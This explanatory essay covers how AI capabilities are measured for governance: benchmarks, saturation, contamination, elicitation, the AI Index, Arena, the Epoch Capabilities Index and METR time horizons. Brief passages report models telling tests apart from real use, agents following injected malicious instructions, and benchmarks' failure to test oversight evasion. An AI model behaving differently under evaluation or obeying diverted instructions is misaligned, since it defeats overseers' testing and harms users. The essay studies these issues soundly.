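# Measuring AI capabilities and performance as a basis for governance

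## What Dafoe's 2018 agenda asked for

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, company policies, international agreements and the institutions behind them. Much of it depends on measurement. A government that wants stricter checks on systems that can break into computer networks has to know which systems can do this, and two countries that agree to stop at some level of ability need a way to tell when either has reached it. The usual measures are scores on sets of test tasks, indices that combine many such scores, and the amount of computing that went into a system. All of these are indirect measures of what a system can do, because nobody can observe that directly.

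Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early statement of the problem in August 2018. His *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) laid out a research agenda for a field that GovAI described that year as being in its infancy. The agenda concentrates on extreme risks and has three parts: the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and what ideal governance would look like. The technical part covers measurement in a short section headed "Assessing AI Progress".

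### Measuring, modelling, forecasting

That section covers three tasks. Researchers first measure what goes into AI and what comes out, then model how the two are related. Finally, they try to forecast using the measurements, the models and some expert judgement.

Dafoe wanted to model AI progress with something like an economist's production function, with computing power, data, talent and money as inputs and progress as the output. The simplest version extends a trend, and he cites Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's finding that the computing used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months over about five years. This only helps if the trend continues and if somebody can say what it means for outcomes people care about, and Dafoe warns that either condition may fail. He still wanted explicit models with testable predictions, because a model that fails at least gives "hard evidence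 of our ignorance". Forecasting also raises the question of how well calibrated the forecasters are, meaning whether the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

All of this depends on measurement. Dafoe lists five plausible inputs to AI progress (computing power, talent, data, insight and money) and asks whether researchers can define them usefully or find proxies. Money is easy enough to count, but insight is not. He then asks which capabilities matter most, and whether anyone can build "sensible, tractable, strategically relevant" performance measures that would track or predict the arrival of transformative capabilities, meaning those able to bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power.

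A test that shows a system can already write working attack software tracks that capability. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law would find it more useful to have a measure that predicts the capability, by rising a year before any system has it. Such a measure is much harder to check, because the prediction can only be confirmed afterwards.

Dafoe also wanted every measure broken down by actor, to show which companies and countries hold the inputs, capabilities and performance, and how fast each one's share is changing. He worried about races in which developers cut corners on safety, and asked whether such races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. Studying that question requires knowing the margin, which a world average does not show. He singled out China as relatively poorly understood and potentially pivotal. His colleague Jeffrey Ding had begun comparing countries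 that year with an index of their AI potential, in a report on China's AI strategy.

The agenda could cite only one existing tracker of AI performance, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. EFF launched it because no single place gave a good record of the best results on well-defined machine learning problems, and because it wanted to know which kinds of AI it should prepare for on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts". The tracker combined eight earlier collections with results from research papers. It grouped them by problem, such as recognising images, and then by metric, with a date for each score. The areas covered included chess, Atari video games, speech recognition, translation and reading comprehension.

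It was a useful catalogue, but a long way from what Dafoe was asking for. Its basic unit was the problem, so a reader could see that image recognition had improved and could not easily see where China stood. It was also already dormant: EFF worked on it during 2017 and has not updated it since. (Another tracker did exist. Stanford's AI Index had come out in November 2017, as Stanford News (2017) reported, but Dafoe does not mention it.)

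### Why governments would want the numbers

Dafoe was writing for researchers. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, made the case to governments in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. The paper begins with developments that took policymakers by surprise. Facial recognition spread through private companies such as Clearview AI, and convincing fake videos appeared, before policymakers had worked out a response, even though researchers had been developing the underlying techniques in public for more than a decade. Governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. For AI, they mostly consulted experts when an issue arose, which is slow and depends on somebody noticing the issue.

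Their proposal separates measurement from monitoring. Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about some question; monitoring is repeating it, so that changes show up. They wanted governments to do the core of this work themselves. Officials would then choose the questions, the state would build up a staff who understand the technology, and it could reuse the same data and tools when priorities changed. Whittlestone and Clark list six uses:

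- checking that deployed systems comply with regulation, and checking again later, because companies keep updating them
- ranking products on traits such as fairness or energy use, so that buyers can compare them and sellers have a reason to improve
- giving impact assessments common standards, so that companies do not end up marking their own work
- comparing the strengths of different countries
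- directing research money, for instance to a field with many papers and little progress on its tests
- early warning, for instance by watching who is using very large amounts of computing

Their best evidence comes from face recognition. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year the US standards institute NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found large demographic disparities. Measurement can therefore change what companies do, but whether a system recognises one group of faces as well as another is a better-defined question than how capable a general-purpose model is. *Measuring AI Development*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, tried a similar method, and it too followed specific research areas such as speaker recognition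 and image synthesis.

Whittlestone and Clark also proposed that governments examine only what any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies. This keeps the proposal modest, but it leaves out any model that a company uses internally and has not released.

They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the gap, surprised lawmakers would write hurried laws, and private funders would pay for measurement that suited commercial interests. They were right at least that others would do the measuring. Two of the main general measures today, the AI Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, come from outside government, though from a university and a non-profit rather than companies.

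### What goes into a score

A *capability* is what an AI system can do under favourable conditions, while *performance* is how well it does on a given task in a given test setup. People often confuse the two. A model that multiplies large numbers correctly when it has room to write out the steps, but gets them wrong when it must answer at once, has one capability and two levels of performance. Researchers observe only performance and have to infer capability from it.

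A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One closely watched benchmark from 2010 to 2017 was ImageNet, a collection of photographs for a program to label.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, as when five models all score between 93% and 95%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio *R*, then computed exp(−*R*²). This index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the uncertainty and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, indicating high or very high saturation.

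It is safer to say that saturation is common than that it affects 48% of benchmarks, because the exact count depends on how the formula treats test size. To stop large benchmarks from dominating, the formula treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. For top scores of 95% and 93% on 400 questions, that gives an index of about 0.93. Counting all 400 questions gives about 0.24, which would put the same benchmark in the "low" band. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts across their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band.

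*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. A model trained on the answer key to a chemistry exam may do well on the exam without being able to do the chemistry. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, increasingly reflected exposure to the relevant code during training. Some of the benchmark's automatic checks also rejected solutions that worked, so it could overstate a model's ability on one task and understate it on another.

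Models gain their capabilities through training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes stage by stage. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a language model spends weeks or months learning to predict text from an enormous number of examples. It learns, for instance, that "Paris" is a likely continuation of "The capital of France is". In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, the developer rewards the model for outputs that score well. If the model writes a program that passes its checks, for example, the training process makes similar answers more likely.

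*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Training compute is an input in Dafoe's sense, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, which is partly why some laws use it as a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computing while the model is answering. Training compute does not include the computing done while answering.

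### What a low score cannot prove

*Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and other effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. It can affect test results as much as the model does.

In a hypothetical example, a model called Heron is tested on 100 small programs, each with a security flaw, and passes an item if it writes a working attack. In the first run it gets one attempt per program and no tools, and it passes 4. A second team lets it run its own code, read the error messages and try again up to twenty times, and it passes 63. Heron has not changed between the runs, so it had the capability all along, and anyone who took the first result as proof that it could not attack software was wrong.

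Even a score of zero would not rule out a dangerous capability. If Heron had failed all 100 items in the first run, we could say with 95% confidence that its success rate was below about 3%, since 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is just under 0.05. But that limit applies only to similar programs, with the same prompt and no tools, and a patient attacker with better software might get more out of the same model. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

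The 63 working attacks are much stronger evidence. If the solutions were not in the training data and Heron did not find a loophole in the scoring, then it can carry out these attacks. The score does not prove that Heron could break into a company. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the messiness of real tasks.

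Dafoe's appendix on forecasting describes the two kinds of error with conditional probabilities. Let *E* be the important event (a model can attack real software) and *Y* the indicator (it passes the test). A good indicator has P(*Y* | *E*) close to 1, meaning it is usually present when the event has happened, and P(not *Y* | not *E*) close to 1, meaning it is usually absent otherwise. Weak elicitation lowers the first probability and contamination lowers the second. A regulator who relies on the test will approve a dangerous model in the first case and burden a harmless one in the second.

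### Four tests for a measure

In the same appendix, Dafoe asks for indicators that are relevant, accurate, well specified and hard to "game". Those criteria, the request for a breakdown by actor, and what happened to the EFF tracker suggest four tests for any proposed measure.

1. Does it capture something that matters for policy, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks or replace a large group of workers?
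2. Can it be compared across companies and countries, and from one year to the next?
3. Is it current?
4. Can a developer raise the number without the underlying ability, or keep it low while the ability grows?

A measure can rarely do well on all four, because they conflict. Scores are easiest to compare over time when the questions stay fixed, but fixed questions leak into training data and give developers a constant target to aim for. Akhtar and colleagues found somewhat more saturation among older benchmarks and no sign that keeping the questions private helped, although only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. They recommend refreshing the questions, but this can make scores harder to compare. The EFF tracker included the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, with a warning that its scores were not a stable metric because the questions had to change every year.

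## The AI Index and the limits of reported benchmark scores

The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It has run since 2017 and is the closest thing the field has to a statistical yearbook. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, has nine chapters on subjects from research and technical performance to medicine, education and public opinion. It is written for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public.

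Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International chair the AI Index's steering committee. Stanford HAI calls the Index independent, and makes a good argument that neutral measurement matters because organisations with a stake in AI's success produce so much of the data. However, two committee members work for companies whose models the Index ranks: Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, and James Manyika of Google.

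The AI Index draws its data from many sources, including LinkedIn, GitHub, McKinsey and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Its chapter on what AI can do, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), uses scores from public leaderboards and from companies' own papers, blog posts and product announcements. It assumes that the companies' numbers are accurate. It also mentions cases in which outside testers got lower scores than the developer had reported, so this assumption will sometimes be wrong.

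### What the April 2026 edition found

The most prominent result is for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix a described fault in a real piece of software. Stanford HAI reports that the best model's score rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The best raw score, which is the share of faults fixed, was 76.8% in February 2026.

Stanford HAI plots very different tests on one chart by expressing model scores as a percentage of human performance. OSWorld, for example, has 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, such as handling files or moving information between programs. The best model's success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, while computer science students manage about 72%, which puts the model at 92% of the human level. That percentage also depends on which humans took the test, so less skilled students would have made the model look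 better.

Progress was uneven. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, by solving five of the six problems within the normal time limit. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test with 180 designs of analogue clock, was right only about half the time, compared with about 90% for humans. When they misread a clock, the median error was three minutes for humans and one to three hours for models. An official who knew only the olympiad result would have badly overestimated how well these models read clocks.

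AI systems are also nearing the maximum score on some tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level cybersecurity challenges, the share that AI agents solved without guidance rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%, which leaves about three unsolved.

### The 42% error rate

Stanford HAI devotes several pages to the unreliability of benchmarks. It claims that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on a set of school mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a popular collection of word problems for children. The 42% figure appears in the chapter's highlights, but it is almost certainly a mistake.

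*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find bad benchmark questions. The method assumes that a model's average score sums up its ability. If so, models that do well overall should tend to do better on each question, and a question that strong models fail and weak models pass is probably flawed. The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how far they departed from this pattern, and experts checked the top 50 in each. In the worst benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws.

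Stanford HAI seems to have printed the counts as percentages. Its chart includes values of 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible for 50 questions because each question is worth two percentage points. Even the correct percentages would not be error rates for the whole benchmark, because they describe only the 50 questions that looked worst.

GSM8K's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 5%, which covers ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When they checked the first 100 questions, they found about 30% invalid, nearly all because of the automatic grader. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

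Errors at these lower rates can still change how models rank. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top of the models compared after the earlier team corrected the original GSM8K.

### How far behind is China?

Dafoe wanted measures that show each country's position, and the Index's finding about the United States and China was one of its most widely repeated. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap in model performance has "effectively closed". *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's summary for general readers, says that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" (Lynch, 2026). Both base this on a rating from a website called Arena.

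A visitor to Arena types in a request, and two models answer it without showing their names. The visitor votes for the better answer. Arena combines thousands of these votes into ratings like those of chess players, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. On the usual chess scale, ignoring ties, the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

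In March 2026 the highest-rated American model on Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the highest-rated Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI reports this 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7%, but that percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. The rating formula gives a more informative figure, which is that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

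That lead is small, but it was not shrinking. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model, which corresponds to a 51–49 split. The large American lead disappeared between 2023 and early 2025, and the gap has fluctuated since.

Arena measures which answers people like. This is useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but voters may not notice a security hole in a program. Stanford HAI acknowledges that preferences may not match correctness and that voters can favour longer answers or a particular style. It used ratings that adjust for style, which should help with part of this. It also reports an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that companies can test variants of a model privately, which makes the published rankings harder to compare. They found that training on Arena-style data raises scores on Arena-style tests, so a high rating may partly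 reflect training for Arena.

Other results in the same chapter give quite different gaps:

| Test (early 2026) | What the model does | Best US model | Best Chinese model | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Writes answers that people vote on | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in existing software | 76.8% | 75.8% | 1 percentage point |
| CorpFin | Answers questions about long credit agreements | 67.0% | 68.3% | China ahead by about 1 |
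| Vibe Code Bench | Builds a whole web application | 57.6% | 31.5% | 26 percentage points |

The Vibe Code Bench chart shows only one Chinese model, so another might have scored higher. But a 26-point gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race has "effectively closed".

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, published its own comparison, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found a difference in security, which Arena votes do not measure. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American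 models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

There are several reasons why CAISI's picture differs from Stanford's:

- **Difficulty.** If two models both answer an easy request well, voters will split about evenly, however far apart the models are on hard work. Long engineering tasks separate them.
- **Which model stands for China.** CAISI tested only DeepSeek. In March 2026 DeepSeek's best Arena rating was 1,424, so the American lead over DeepSeek was about twice the lead over China as a whole.
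- **Date.** CAISI tested models that were available in 2025, and the Index's figures are from about half a year later.
- **Test setup.** CAISI ran the models itself, with its own choice of tools and prompts. A different setup could have drawn more out of either side.

CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China, so it has an interest in the results, much as companies have an interest in their own scores. That is a reason to look for independent replications, but it does not make the results wrong.

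Arena is a reasonable way to judge whether Chinese companies can make chatbots that people like as much as American ones. The question behind Dafoe's interest in races is how large the leader's margin is in capabilities that affect national power. The engineering and cybersecurity tests, which gave the United States a clearer lead, are much more relevant to that question.

### What the tests leave out

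The evaluation gap between test scores and practical usefulness affects all these comparisons. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed significant human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they had AI help, but believed it had sped them up. Both studies involved older models, so the size of the effect may well have changed, but the second is still a reason to be cautious about relying on users' impressions.

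The best-known benchmarks also may not measure the capabilities that regulators worry about. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked this for the European Union's AI Act in *Bench-2-CoP*. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists capabilities and behavioural tendencies that matter for severe risks, which they sorted into 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies. They then reviewed five large developers' public documents to see which benchmarks the companies use, and chose six benchmarks to analyse, including a newer one that did not appear in those documents.

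The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions by the team's count, too many to sort by hand. Human experts therefore labelled a sample of 597, and the team tested which of three AI models agreed most closely with those labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model then classified all the questions.

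It found no questions that tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. These capabilities matter most in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. Five questions concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 concerned cyberattacks. The classifier counted more than 100,000 as tests of a model's tendency to make things up, mostly because it put ordinary factual questions in that category.

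The total of 194,955 appears inflated. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but Truong and colleagues report 14,000. The counts probably differ because the downloadable files include about 100,000 practice questions that nobody uses for scoring. Removing these questions would not change the zeros, because it could not increase the number of capabilities covered.

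The choice of benchmarks matters more. The team left out coding and mathematics tests and did not cover the specialised, often confidential evaluations that companies commission from outside groups, so some companies may test for loss of control in ways the study did not capture. The study does show that a company could publish excellent scores on these six benchmarks without giving a regulator any evidence about loss of control. A multiple-choice exam is also a poor way to find out whether a model would hide its actions.

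The Index does somewhat better than those six benchmarks. It tracks Cybench and also MLE-bench, which tests agents on 75 machine learning competitions and so covers part of AI research. The best success rate on MLE-bench rose from about 17% in 2024 to 64.4% in early 2026. But the Index's technical chapter has no benchmark for evading oversight.

### Eight months later

The 2026 edition of the AI Index came out in April, and most of its scores date from February and March. Two newer tests show how much had changed by the end of the year.

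ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small, game-like environments without instructions. The model has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what the goal is, so the test measures learning in an unfamiliar situation more than knowledge. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment and that leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Elicitation therefore made a difference of about 30 points for a single model. The Index covers only the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2.

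The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two slightly older leading models, so about half of the 13-month rise came after those two models.

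This makes the Index a risky guide to what AI cannot do. A minister who read in December that AI agents "still fail roughly one in three attempts" would be reading about models from the previous winter. Bengio and colleagues make the same criticism of existing reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, calling them "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

### Why the Index is still worth having

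The AI Index is slow to publish, but it can still show long trends well. Its chart of scores against human baselines goes back to 2012 and shows test after test starting far below the human level, then reaching or passing it. A single score from a company's launch announcement can't show that pattern, and an error in one benchmark, even a large one, wouldn't change it much.

Readers can also check the Index's figures, because Stanford HAI publishes the raw data and names the source of each chart. A reader can trace the 42% figure back to its source, for example, and find the mistake. The Index reports criticisms of Arena in the same chapter that relies on Arena's ratings. Unlike the EFF tracker, it breaks many of its figures down by country and company, as Dafoe asked.

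The AI Index also records what companies stop disclosing. Lynch reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year. If developers keep publishing less, a body that collects what is still public and records what no longer is becomes more useful to governments, even though its own data gets worse.

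## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the attempt at one scale

In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 92% of the school word problems in GSM8K and 1% of a set of practice questions for AIME, an American mathematics contest. By August 2025 GPT-5 was scoring 91% on the contest questions and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which collected these results, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Each test can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-4 did no better on the contest questions than Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, because both got almost everything wrong.

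Few models are tested on the same benchmarks. When Epoch first built a common scale, it had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the overlaps in this incomplete data to put all the models on one scale.

### How the scores become one number

Suppose one model has taken only an easy exam and another only a hard one. Nobody can compare their scores directly. But if a third model has taken both, and got 80% on the easy exam and 30% on the hard one, we learn something about how far apart the exams are. Exam boards use a method of this kind, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch applies it to AI models with this formula:

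expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the expected score changes as *C* moves away from *D*.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI as an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. In WeirdML, models write code for unusual machine learning problems, while ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

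| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For WeirdML at ECI 150, *C* − *D* is 4.6. Multiplying by 0.08 gives 0.368, which the formula converts to a score of 59%. The last row comes from solving the formula for *C* − *D*. A score of 80% requires α(*C* − *D*) = ln 4, or about 1.39, and a score of 20% requires −1.39, so the two capability levels are 2.77/α apart. ARC-AGI separates models close to 145 well, but a model at 120 would score almost zero and a model at 170 would get almost full marks. WeirdML separates models less sharply over a much wider range.

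Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. Real scores scatter around the formula's prediction, so many combinations of values are plausible, and Epoch uses Bayesian statistics to work out how plausible each one is. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, and the 90% credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about its capability. The calculation does not use a model's release date, developer or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

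The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is arbitrary, as it is in Arena's ratings, so percentage differences between models' values are meaningless.

Because Epoch fits all the scores together, new results can change the scores of old models. In a dataset that ended in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3. Both changes are well within the intervals, but a rule that applied only to the higher-scoring model would have switched from Google's model to OpenAI's.

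### The paper behind the index, and who paid for it

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work, and two of the paper's five authors are from the company. The code is public, so anyone can check the calculation. Bias is more likely to enter through the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding image tests would therefore tend to help Google, and adding coding tests would tend to help Anthropic.

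Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, though they say this is "of course not the case", and try the simplest version to see whether it works. It works fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It works less well for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think the formula overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

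They also found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. That is about 13 ECI points a year, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch's analyses agree that progress sped up, but the size of the change depends on how the trend lines are fitted. The analysis with data to December 2025 took the highest ECI score reached by each date and fitted a line with a single bend. The best fit put the bend at April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The bend could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

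Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The first such models came out in September 2024, slightly after the estimated date of the change. The method may explain the mismatch, because it fits a line that can change slope but cannot jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the slope would have to change before they arrived.

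Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that restriction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's time horizon (described below) and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit gave reasoning models a separate line, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch does not give an exact growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch also warns that the other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

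In data up to September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extending that trend, Epoch AI projected a best score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174.

The next record was at the top of that interval. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169 and about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) then reported that OpenAI's newer model was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Two companies reaching a similar level within weeks makes a fluke less likely, but it is too early to call this another acceleration.

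### METR's time horizon

An ECI score is hard to picture. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for severe risks, measures capability in a more familiar unit, working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and records their times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of the same shape as Epoch's:

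probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task has the same effect as going from ten hours to twenty.

GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. GPT-5 does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, because a person who already knows the project would be faster.

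The time horizon and the ECI are closely correlated. Ho and colleagues fitted a relationship between the two measures using about 60% of the models in METR's data, then tested it on the rest. Their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months, compared with METR's original figure of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

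METR's tasks were too short for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. METR tested an early version in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, but it had very few of the latter. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the top of Mythos Preview's interval is well beyond the longest task. The current version of the collection, released in January, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of these, and the other times were estimates. METR also found in the March note that the choice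 of tasks mattered more than the choice of statistical method, so fitting a better curve would not solve the problem.

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most recently, in a December 2026 headline on its website, it said that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

The Mythos Preview result could still support some rules. A rule for models with a time horizon above eight hours would have covered Mythos Preview even at the bottom of the interval, but a rule for models that can do a month's work would be unenforceable until somebody builds tasks that long.

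### What a single score leaves out

The ECI can hide a skill that a regulator cares about. A model built for breaking into computer networks might get a modest ECI because it does poorly on mathematics and general knowledge. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test, which is meant to capture a broad ability useful in many tasks, and acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. The ECI is therefore a poor trigger for rules about a particular danger, though it might be a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first.

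Epoch also has to rely partly on scores that developers choose to publish. It limits the effect of selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and taking other scores from independent leaderboards. It has no similar way to correct for developers training their models to do well on the benchmarks, so it says its index may overestimate some models.

### Is every point the same size?

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not rise linearly with the ECI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this caveat doesn't go far enough, because the equal steps come from the formula rather than from the models.

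Under Epoch's formula, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 is one unit of capability, and so is going from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and make those steps unequal. Lewis grants that swapping the curve would not change the overall picture much. A bigger worry is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

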